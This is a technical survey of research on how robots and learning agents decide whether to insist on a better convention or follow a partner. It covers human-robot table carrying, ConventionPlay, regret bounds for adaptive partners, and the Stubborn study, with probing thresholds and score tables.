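People rated the adaptable robot as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted (p = .048), but were not significantly more satisfied with it. A fifth of those who worked with the insistent robot criticised its behaviour, for example by calling it poorly designed. People also trusted the adaptable robot no less than the cross-trained one, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarises similar results from three settings, in which teams did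 better when the robot accounted for people adapting to it than when it only adapted to them.

A pilot study with 30 people showed how a robot that estimates its partner's adaptability can misjudge it. The robot assumed that people considered only the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching conventions at the same time, like two pedestrians who step to the same side. When the person went back to their original choice, the robot took this as adaptability, because the person was now doing what the robot had done one step earlier. The main study used a three-step history, which let the robot recognise the return as a refusal to adapt.

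People who had refused once usually refused again. In a repeated version with 43 people, those who had refused trusted the robot more after it gave in, but only 13% of them switched when it tried again. They had finished the task their own way and become more confident that they could.

Another 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to adapt in the first task, 79% refused in the second, compared with half of those who had adapted. One person expected the robot to move over eventually, "so I stood my ground". Giving in can therefore teach a person to keep refusing to adapt, which can't happen with a strictly fixed partner because it doesn't learn. But behaviour in the first task explained only 12% of the variation in the second, so a robot shouldn't assume that someone who refused once will always refuse.

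Some people may refuse to adapt because they don't know what the robot can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models how people's expectations of a robot change over time. The robot chooses between revealing its abilities through its actions and taking the best action given what the person already knows. Teams did significantly better with this robot than with robots that assumed the person would adapt completely.

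### A simple rule for when probing pays

The main considerations are easier to see in a simplified game of T rounds. Following the partner's convention earns b points per round, and a better convention would earn a. Probing takes k rounds, which earn nothing. The partner can switch with probability p, and after the k rounds the agent knows for certain whether it has switched.

Following from the start earns bT. Probing earns a in each of the remaining T − k rounds if the partner switches and b if it doesn't, so its expected total is

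(T − k) · [p · a + (1 − p) · b].

This is more than bT when

p > bk / ((a − b)(T − k)).

The threshold is the reward lost while probing divided by the extra reward from a successful switch. With k = 4 and a = 1, it takes these values:

| Reward per round from following, b | Threshold in a 20-round game | Threshold in a 200-round game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
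| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.18 |

In a 20-round game with b = 0.5, probing is worthwhile if the chance that the partner can switch is above 25%. With b = 0.9, it is never worthwhile, because even a partner who is sure to switch would bring the agent only 16 points, while following earns 18. In a 200-round game, probing with b = 0.9 is worthwhile if the chance is above 18%.

In practice, an agent can stop probing at any time, and each refusal makes a switch less likely. Suppose r rounds remain and the partner has probability q of switching in the next one. One more round of insisting is worthwhile if

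q > b / ((a − b)r + b).

Using the five equally likely values of α from the table-carrying model, and assuming that a partner who switches doesn't go back, a 20-round game with a = 1 and b = 0.5 gives the following:

| Rounds already spent insisting | Chance of a switch in the next round | Chance needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.115 | 0.059 |
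| 5 | 0.082 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.067 |

The agent should insist for up to six rounds and then follow. This earns an average of 15.5 points across the five kinds of partner, compared with 10 for always following. Insisting is the right choice on average even though it does worse with every fixed partner, earning 7 points instead of 10. With b = 0.9, the agent should follow from the start, even though it could stop insisting early.

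In the table-carrying study, Nikolaidis and his co-authors suggest that a robot might learn how adaptable a person is by disagreeing with them where this would do little harm, such as in an open room, to prepare for a narrow corridor where disagreement would do more. It might do this even when the person is already doing the right thing.

*Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) considers cases where a player gives up almost nothing by testing a partner. Each player plans an action, gets an imperfect look at the other's plan and can then revise their own. If looking is accurate and revising carries little penalty, a player has a strong incentive to look for a cooperative partner even when such partners are extremely rare. The simple rule gives a similar result, since its threshold approaches zero as k does.

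### Training with partners who know only some conventions

Both the robot and the simple rule need a list of conventions and their values. In ConventionPlay, a three-stage method, Sriraman and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning and a population of partners to train an agent to probe. They compare the problem to two strangers who each speak several languages and may have to try a few before finding the best one they share.

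First, they train 30 or 40 agents separately by self-play, depending on the game. These become the fixed partners, and the researchers group them into conventions using a cross-play table. One way to do this is to treat each agent's row of scores as a list of numbers and group agents whose lists are similar. Writing x_i for agent i's row, scaled to the range of possible scores, the similarity of two agents is

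exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²).

This example uses invented scaled scores for two clockwise cooks and one anticlockwise cook, in that order. Each clockwise cook's row is (1, 1, 0.05), and the anticlockwise cook's is (0.05, 0.05, 1). The two clockwise cooks belong together because they have a similarity of 1 to each other and about 0.07 to the anticlockwise cook.

The other way to group agents is to approximate the whole table by matrix factorisation. Each convention s gets a value w_s, and each agent i gets a weight z_is for how strongly it belongs to that convention. The method adjusts these numbers until the score of each pair is close to

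z_i1 · w₁ · z_j1 + … + z_iq · w_q · z_jq,

where q is the number of conventions. This assumes that two agents who follow the same convention work well together, which can fail when the partners need different roles. A cook who only loads pots and one who only serves do well together, but each does badly with a copy of itself. Putting them in one group wrongly predicts that the copies will succeed, and separating them wrongly predicts that the two cooks will fail together. Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that their three games roughly satisfy the assumption. They also have to choose q, and they set it using their knowledge of each game.

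Grouping partners by convention keeps the most common convention from dominating the training. In one version of the matching game, where two players score by choosing compatible actions, the four conventions were equally valuable but contained 1, 1, 2 and 6 actions. Self-play mostly led to the largest. Training an agent by first choosing a convention at random and then a partner who follows it raised the agent's reward by up to 40% with partners distributed evenly across the conventions.

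In the second stage, the researchers create adaptive partners with limited repertoires by training each one as a best response to fixed partners from at least two conventions, but never all of them. Training with fixed partners tends to produce followers, so these adaptive partners follow the other player's lead within the conventions they know.

The final agent then trains with both the fixed and the adaptive partners. Because the adaptive partners have limited repertoires, the agent may have to try the second-best convention, and then the third, before giving up. If they could follow every convention, it would need to try only the best. In an April 2026 version of the work, the researchers show the agent heading first for the most valuable meeting place and then for the next, until its partner joins it.

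### The cost with fixed partners

Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent in a matching game, where players meet at one of six landmarks, and in an assembly task with five ways to make an object. In the matching game, they paired it with a fixed partner who always chose the least valuable action. The agent tried other actions for three to six steps before following the partner, while most of the other methods settled in one to three. The game lasts 20 steps, so each step without a match loses 5% of the reward possible with that partner.

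The researchers report an overall performance loss of 0–5% with fixed partners when conventions differ in value, and about equal performance across the methods when they don't. The detailed scores only partly support this. The table compares the two versions of ConventionPlay with the highest-scoring of seven alternatives in each setting. Scores range from 0 to 100, but 100 is impossible when some partners know only the less valuable conventions.

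| Game | Values of the conventions | Best alternative | ConventionPlay, similar rows | ConventionPlay, factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Equal | 95.6 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Matching | Partly different | 41.8 | 41.2 | 40.7 |
| Matching | All different | 37.4 | 36.6 | 36.4 |
| Landmarks | Equal | 97.5 | 91.1 | 78.2 |
| Landmarks | Partly different | 66.0 | 65.8 | 64.9 |
| Landmarks | All different | 56.5 | 60.6 | 57.9 |
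| Assembly | Equal | 90.0 | 83.1 | 79.4 |
| Assembly | Partly different | 81.3 | 74.3 | 70.8 |
| Assembly | All different | 44.3 | 44.7 | 31.1 |

The claim fits the matching and landmark games when the conventions differ in value. ConventionPlay loses at most about one point there, and it comes first when all the landmarks have different values. In the assembly task, it loses 7 to 10.5 points when the values partly differ. When they all differ, one version loses 13 points and the other gains slightly.

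Comparing ConventionPlay with the best of seven alternatives, chosen after seeing the results, makes it look somewhat worse. But compared with fictitious co-play alone, it still loses 4 or 7 points in the assembly task with partly different values.

The losses when conventions are equally valuable are harder to explain, because probing for a better one can't help. One possible reason is that the agent learned to commit early because it also trained with followers, who need someone to commit first. Committing early wastes time if a fixed partner has already chosen something else.

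An average score can also hide some of what an agent loses by probing its partner. Sriraman and colleagues divide each score by the best possible score with the same partner, as Wang and colleagues do, and call the result efficiency. In the matching game with all values different, fictitious co-play reaches 95%, while the two versions of ConventionPlay reach 86% and 87%. The gap is eight or nine percentage points, although the scores in the table differ by only about one. The agent has most reason to probe partners with low-value conventions, and these partners contribute little to the average score.

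### The gain with adaptive partners

The adaptive test partners came in two sets. One set consists of learned followers, made from a separate group of fixed agents but in the same way as the training partners, which gives ConventionPlay some advantage. The other set consists of hand-programmed partners.

In the matching game, each hand-coded partner is a "stubborn tit-for-tat" agent with a default action and one alternative. It repeats the default until the other player chooses the alternative, then plays the alternative for the rest of the game. The landmark version drives towards its default for a fixed time, then switches only if the other player is closest to its alternative. In the assembly task, the hand-coded partner never chooses how to make the object, but does its share if the agent chooses a method the partner knows.

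These are the scores for the version of ConventionPlay that groups similar rows, again beside the best alternative:

| Game | Values | Learned followers: best alternative | Learned followers: ConventionPlay | Hand-coded: best alternative | Hand-coded: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Equal | 72.0 | 85.5 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| Matching | All different | 48.1 | 52.6 | 15.9 | 17.2 |
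| Landmarks | Equal | 94.4 | 93.5 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| Landmarks | All different | 53.7 | 66.1 | 27.9 | 36.6 |
| Assembly | Equal | 82.7 | 83.2 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| Assembly | All different | 14.5 | 53.7 | 24.8 | 58.6 |

When all the values differ, ConventionPlay scores highest with both sets of partners in all three games. Its margin is very large in the assembly task, fairly large in the landmark game, and less than 2 points with the tit-for-tat agents in the matching game. The factorisation version also scores slightly higher than the best alternative there, but its efficiency is 42%, compared with 49% for fictitious co-play.

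The matching game has eight actions, which may explain the small gain. A tit-for-tat agent responds to only one of the seven actions other than its default, and the trained agent can't tell which. Three to six steps of probing aren't enough to try all seven, even if the agent tries a new one at every step. If the alternative is only slightly better than the default, finding it may not make up for the rounds lost. By contrast, the hand-coded partner in the assembly task accepts any method it knows, so leading is much more likely to help.

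Another test varied how many steps learned followers could adapt for before they were made to repeat their last action. When the partner stopped adapting early, ConventionPlay did up to 5% worse than the leading alternatives, but its advantage grew the longer the partner kept adapting. Adding more kinds of adaptive partner to the training population also helped, but the benefit levelled off after a moderate number.

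### Two followers waiting for each other

Some of the gain comes from breaking a deadlock, even when there is no better convention to find. With equal values in the matching game, fictitious co-play scores 95 with fixed partners but only 66 with learned followers, although the followers can use more conventions. It scores 93 with the tit-for-tat agents, which also adapt but keep playing their default until they see the alternative, giving a follower something to match.

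In the assembly task, an agent trained with partners who always choose a method can safely wait to see which one they choose. If it chooses first, it may have to undo its work or spend time changing tools. But if both players have learned to wait, each sees only an idle partner, and neither can tell from the game which method to use.

SyKLRBR, another method in the comparison, trains agents in levels, each learning to play with all the levels below. With equal values in the assembly task, its five-level version scores 88 with fixed partners, 9 with learned followers and 4 with the hand-coded partner that never chooses. SyKLRBR does include adaptive partners in training, but they have practised with every convention. Sriraman and colleagues attribute the difference to ConventionPlay's limited repertoires, though the number of adaptive partners in each training population may matter too.

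If a partner never chooses, the agent should go first, but this can fail when two trained agents both do it. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024) describes two agents that stay still because each expects the other to move. One solution is for an agent to plan as if the other were already at its goal. The agent then expects the other to give way, so it moves. But if both agents plan this way, they can deadlock again.

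Acting at random can help when two agents are each waiting for the other to go first. If each goes with probability ½ at every step, exactly one of them goes in half of the steps, so this takes two steps on average. They would usually keep waiting if the probability were tiny, and would always start together if it were 1.

Two agents that have learned to lead may still fail to agree. In the April version, Sriraman and colleagues also paired each agent with a copy of itself. When the conventions in the matching game differed in value, ConventionPlay reached 60% efficiency, compared with 92% for SyKLRBR. But in the landmark game with conventions of different value, ConventionPlay had the highest score of the four methods, at 65%.

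### What changes in a kitchen

Sriraman and colleagues did not test ConventionPlay in Overcooked or with people. Probing could do more harm in a kitchen than in the matching game, where a failed attempt uses up one round and does not hinder the next. A cook who enters a corridor from the wrong end may block it for several steps, and a cook who starts the wrong soup may occupy a pot until someone serves it. The partner also has to notice the attempt, and it may not be able to tell a proposal to switch jobs from an ordinary detour.

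The threshold rule can include these losses if k counts every round of reward the agent loses, including those spent clearing the corridor or the pot. Four steps of probing that leave the kitchen unusable for another six would count as k = 10. In a 20-round game with a = 1 and b = 0.5, probing would be worthwhile only if p were above 1, so the agent should follow its partner.

*NestRL* (2026) studies adaptive partners in a cooking task and offers a way to tell which cook is leading. A cook commits when it first picks up an ingredient of the recipe that the team eventually plates. The agent's commitment step minus the partner's is negative if the agent committed first and positive if it waited. This would help distinguish an agent that changed its partner's choice from one that followed a good choice its partner had already made. A pair that never plates a dish has no commitment steps to compare,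 so researchers would have to count these complete deadlocks separately.

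## What no learner can guarantee, and what happens when both sides insist

A ConventionPlay agent can judge how long to probe because it has trained with partners who know some of the same conventions. Without that training, an agent would have to learn during the game what its partner responds to. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in repeated matrix games, where two players repeatedly choose actions at the same time and a table gives the payoffs for each pair of actions.

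Learning to play with a fixed partner is an ordinary single-agent problem. A matrix game has no changing state for the partner to react to, so the partner draws its action from the same probabilities every round. The learner can count those actions and choose the best reply to their frequencies.

### Two sets of criteria

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, set two requirements for a learner. If the other players settle on stationary policies, meaning ones that ignore the past, the learner must settle on a best response to them. It must also settle on a stationary policy itself. Their algorithm provably does both when it plays a copy of itself in two-player games with two actions per player.

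These requirements apply only in the long run, so they don't limit how much the learner loses before it settles. They also barely address partners who keep reacting. Powers and Shoham's 2004 paper, *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, uses the prisoner's dilemma to show why this matters. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player nothing. Defecting is the best response to every stationary policy. But tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so a learner that always defects against it soon earns 1 per round, when cooperating would earn 3.

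Powers and Shoham's own criteria concern the reward a learner earns, and the learner must meet them within a reasonable number of rounds:

| Criterion | Partner | Average reward the learner must approach |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted optimality | Any member of a class chosen in advance | That of a best response |
| Compatibility | A copy of the learner | That of an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on |
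| Safety | Anyone | The most it can guarantee whatever the partner does |

An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

The designer still has to choose the class of partners. Powers and Shoham's first algorithm covers only stationary partners. In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, they extend it to partners who react to the last k rounds, such as tit-for-tat, where k is 1. The learning period grows with the number of possible sequences of k actions. With six actions, as in Overcooked, there are about 60 million possible sequences of ten actions.

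For partners outside the class, only the safety guarantee remains, and it can be very weak. If two players score 1 for choosing the same one of ten actions and 0 otherwise, the guaranteed average is 0.1. In a kitchen where the partner can block the serving counter, the guaranteed score is zero.

### A first move that cannot be undone

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use a small game to show how a partner can make learning impossible. The learner picks a row and the partner picks a column:

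| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays b1 until the learner first plays a2, then plays b3 forever. Another plays b2 until the learner first plays a1, then plays b3 forever. With either partner, the learner would earn 2 per round if it started with the right action and kept to it. But it doesn't know which partner it has, and the wrong first move limits it to 1 per round from then on. The best it can do for both cases is to choose its first action by coin toss, which gives an expected 1.5 per round.

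Loftin and Oliehoek call the shortfall adaptive regret:

max over e of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ).

Here π is the learner's strategy, φ is the partner's, and V is the long-run average payoff per round. Each plan e, such as always playing a1, comes from a short list. V(e, φ) accounts for how the partner would have responded if the learner had followed e from the start. External regret, which is more common, is calculated as if the partner's moves would have stayed the same. After a thousand rounds of cooperation with tit-for-tat, it would include a loss of 1 point per round for not defecting, as if tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating.

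### Partners who forgive everything

One might blame this failure on the partners' refusal to forgive. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider partners they call open-ended, for whom each plan e has a value μ_e such that

V(e, φ | h) = μ_e for every history h.

Whatever the learner did earlier, committing to e from now on eventually earns the same average. No mistake does permanent harm.

Their theorem shows that this is still not enough. For any N of at least 3, there is a game with N actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 in which every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner that causes it an adaptive regret of at least

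½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. Ignoring δ, this is about 0.06 per round with three actions, 0.32 with ten and 0.48 with a hundred.

The proof uses a game where players score 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. It constructs a partner for each algorithm, and the partner's design depends on whether the algorithm ever stops experimenting.

Suppose the learner does. With a partner who plays at random, it will almost certainly have settled on one action by some round τ. If there are ten actions, it settles on at least one of them no more than a tenth of the time. A second partner plays at random until round τ, and then plays this neglected action whenever the learner chose it in the previous round. By then the learner has usually settled on another action, so it never discovers that the partner would match the neglected one. It averages at most about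 0.2, while always choosing the neglected action would have averaged 1.

Now suppose the learner never stops switching actions. The partner can calculate how long the learner is likely to keep its current action, play at random for slightly longer than that, and only then start to match it. The learner nearly always switches before the matching starts, so it averages about 0.1, when always playing any single action would have earned 1.

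An algorithm may also settle in some games and keep switching in others. If γ is the probability that it never settles when paired with a random partner, and x is (N − 2)/N − δ, the algorithm loses at least x − γ in the first construction and at least γx in the second. The larger of these bounds is smallest when the two are equal, at x²/(1 + x), which is at least x²/2.

Both constructions require knowing the learner's algorithm, and a real partner seldom would. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but does not show how often learning fails in practice. For algorithms that may or may not settle, the theorem may also need a partner that no computer program could implement. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

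Even so, an ordinary partner can create a similar difficulty. Fictitious play is a learning rule that chooses the best response to how often the other player has chosen each action so far. In the two-row game, if the learner has played a1 for 1,000 rounds, a partner using this rule moves to b2 only once the learner has played a2 more than 1,000 times. The partner always switches eventually, so it is open-ended when the players share the same payoffs. But the time it needs grows with the length of the game, and a learner that tests a2 for only 500 rounds would conclude that a2 earns nothing.

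### What a restricted class makes possible

Practical methods avoid the theorem by assuming less troublesome partners. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) work out how much different assumptions help in games that, like Overcooked, have changing states. In their setting, the partner's policy for each game may depend on the policies the learner has used. They compare the learner's reward with what the best single policy would have earned if the learner had used it throughout.

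| What the partner's policy depends on | What the learner can expect |
|---|---|
| All the learner's policies so far | The average loss per game may never shrink |
| Only the latest few, by a rule that may change | The games needed can grow exponentially with the length of each game |
| Only the latest few, by a rule that stays the same | The games needed can grow with the number of policies the learner could use |
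| The same, with similar responses to similar policies | The average loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T games |
| None of them, by a rule that stays the same | An ordinary single-agent problem |

The third row allows very slow learning. Even with two actions, four states and five steps per game, there are 2²⁰ policies, or about a million. The fixed partner is in the last row. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still assumes that the other player reacts only to a limited number of recent policies, so it also excludes fictitious play over the whole history.

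Another approach, suggested by Loftin and Oliehoek, is to assume that a partner adapts only if it expects to gain by doing so. In the two-row game, a partner who is sure the learner will always play a1 has no reason to prepare a punishment, because always playing b1 is simpler and earns as much.

*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) develops this into a class of "socially intelligent" partners, which learn to respond well to anyone and reach efficient outcomes with one another. But a partner in this class could still open with a secret sequence of actions and cooperate fully only with players who complete it, much like the handshake that mixed-play was designed to prevent.

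*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) confirms that an agent cannot be sure of cooperating with such a group without seeing its members play. Given recordings of their play, the agent can imitate a member until the pair reaches a good outcome, then commit to a strategy that gives a learning partner no reason to settle for less. It needs only enough recordings to imitate the opening. If the partners don't have to respond well to outsiders, a single mistake in the opening can ruin the rest of the game. With six actions each, a three-step opening can go in 46,656 ways, and the agent may need to have seen nearly all of them.

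This strategy can do badly if the agent wrongly assumes that its partner belongs to the class. A fixed partner doesn't belong, because it doesn't learn to respond well to anyone. If the agent commits to one action and waits for a fixed partner to match it, the two may earn nothing for the rest of the game.

An agent can also lose many points by making the opposite mistake, taking a slow learner for a fixed partner. In this invented example, a pair earns 1 point per round on a better convention and 0.5 on a worse one. After following the worse convention for 40 of 200 rounds, the agent starts insisting on the better one. Its partner uses fictitious play and would switch after 21 rounds of insistence. But the agent assumes the five levels of adaptability from the table-carrying model, and it gives up after 14 rounds under the stopping rule for probing.

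| What the agent does after round 40 | Points over 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Keeps following | 100 |
| Insists for 14 rounds, then follows | 93 |
| Insists until the partner switches | 159 |

The agent lowers its estimate of how adaptable its partner is after each refusal, even though each round of insisting brings the switch closer. None of the five levels describes a partner like this, so applying Bayes' rule more carefully wouldn't help.

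### When neither side gives way

Insisting works best when the other player adapts. In Powers and Shoham's tournaments, a strategy called Bully commits to whatever gives it the highest payoff once the other player has adapted. An extended version of Bully did well against learning algorithms, but both versions finished near the bottom when each played against a copy of itself. In many of those games, the players' interests conflict, so a player may insist to get a larger share.

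In *Stubborn*, Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky (2023) study disagreement between agents with identical interests. Their motivating example is a guide dog that blocks its handler's way because it has noticed a danger the handler can't see. The handler can push harder and learn from how firmly the dog resists.

In the game, two agents choose between a left and a right reward, each drawn at random between 0 and 10. Each agent sees its own noisy estimate of both rewards, so the two can disagree about which is larger. If they choose the same side, both receive its true value and two new rewards appear. If they choose differently, both get nothing and try again. They can see each other's moves but cannot talk. If both change sides at once, both receive one of the two rewards, chosen at random, so either agent can always end a disagreement by switching.

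The researchers measure stubbornness by

ζ(n, d) = the probability that an agent chooses left again,

given that its estimates favour left by d points and that for the last n turns it has chosen left and its partner right. They trained two agents with PPO in games of 40 turns and measured ζ for d = 5 and n from 0 to 4. The longer the partner had held out, the less likely the agent was to insist. Rachum and colleagues interpret this as the agents using each other's persistence as a signal about the rewards.

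That interpretation is plausible, but the result is preliminary. The agents may simply have learned to end any disagreement after a few turns. It would help to test them with a partner whose persistence is unrelated to its estimates, because an agent that treats persistence as information should learn to ignore it there. In an earlier variant, one agent had more accurate estimates than the other, and the researchers hoped it would learn to show this by holding out longer, but it did not.

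The agents gain little by holding out. A pair that always takes the left reward averages 5 points per turn and never disagrees. A pair that always picks the larger reward would average 6.7, but if one choice in three took an extra turn, its average would fall to 5. This may be why the agents' reward rose only slightly during training. The guide dog has more reason to hold out, since a few seconds of delay matter far less than walking into traffic.

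### When persistence is evidence

How much a refusal reveals depends on whether the partner would have given way if it had known of no reason to refuse. Suppose a handler thinks there is a 20% chance that the path is blocked. An informed dog refuses each push with probability 0.9 if the path is blocked and 0.3 if it is clear. A fixed partner always refuses. These invented numbers give the following beliefs that the path is blocked:

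| Refusals | Certainly informed | Equally likely to be informed or fixed | Certainly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Three refusals from an informed dog should persuade the handler to stop, but the handler learns nothing about the path from a fixed partner's refusals. In the middle column, the handler's belief that they should stop barely rises, because each further refusal also makes it more likely that the partner would refuse regardless.

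A partner who refuses to adapt may therefore be right, and an agent that keeps probing may be pushing that partner to abandon a good decision. This matters little in the original Overcooked kitchens, where both cooks see everything. But in the harder kitchens of Gessler and colleagues, where only one cook can see the recipe, the other should usually follow a partner who keeps loading an unexpected ingredient. A refusal deserves more attention if the partner has given way before, when it had nothing to warn about, than if it has never given way.
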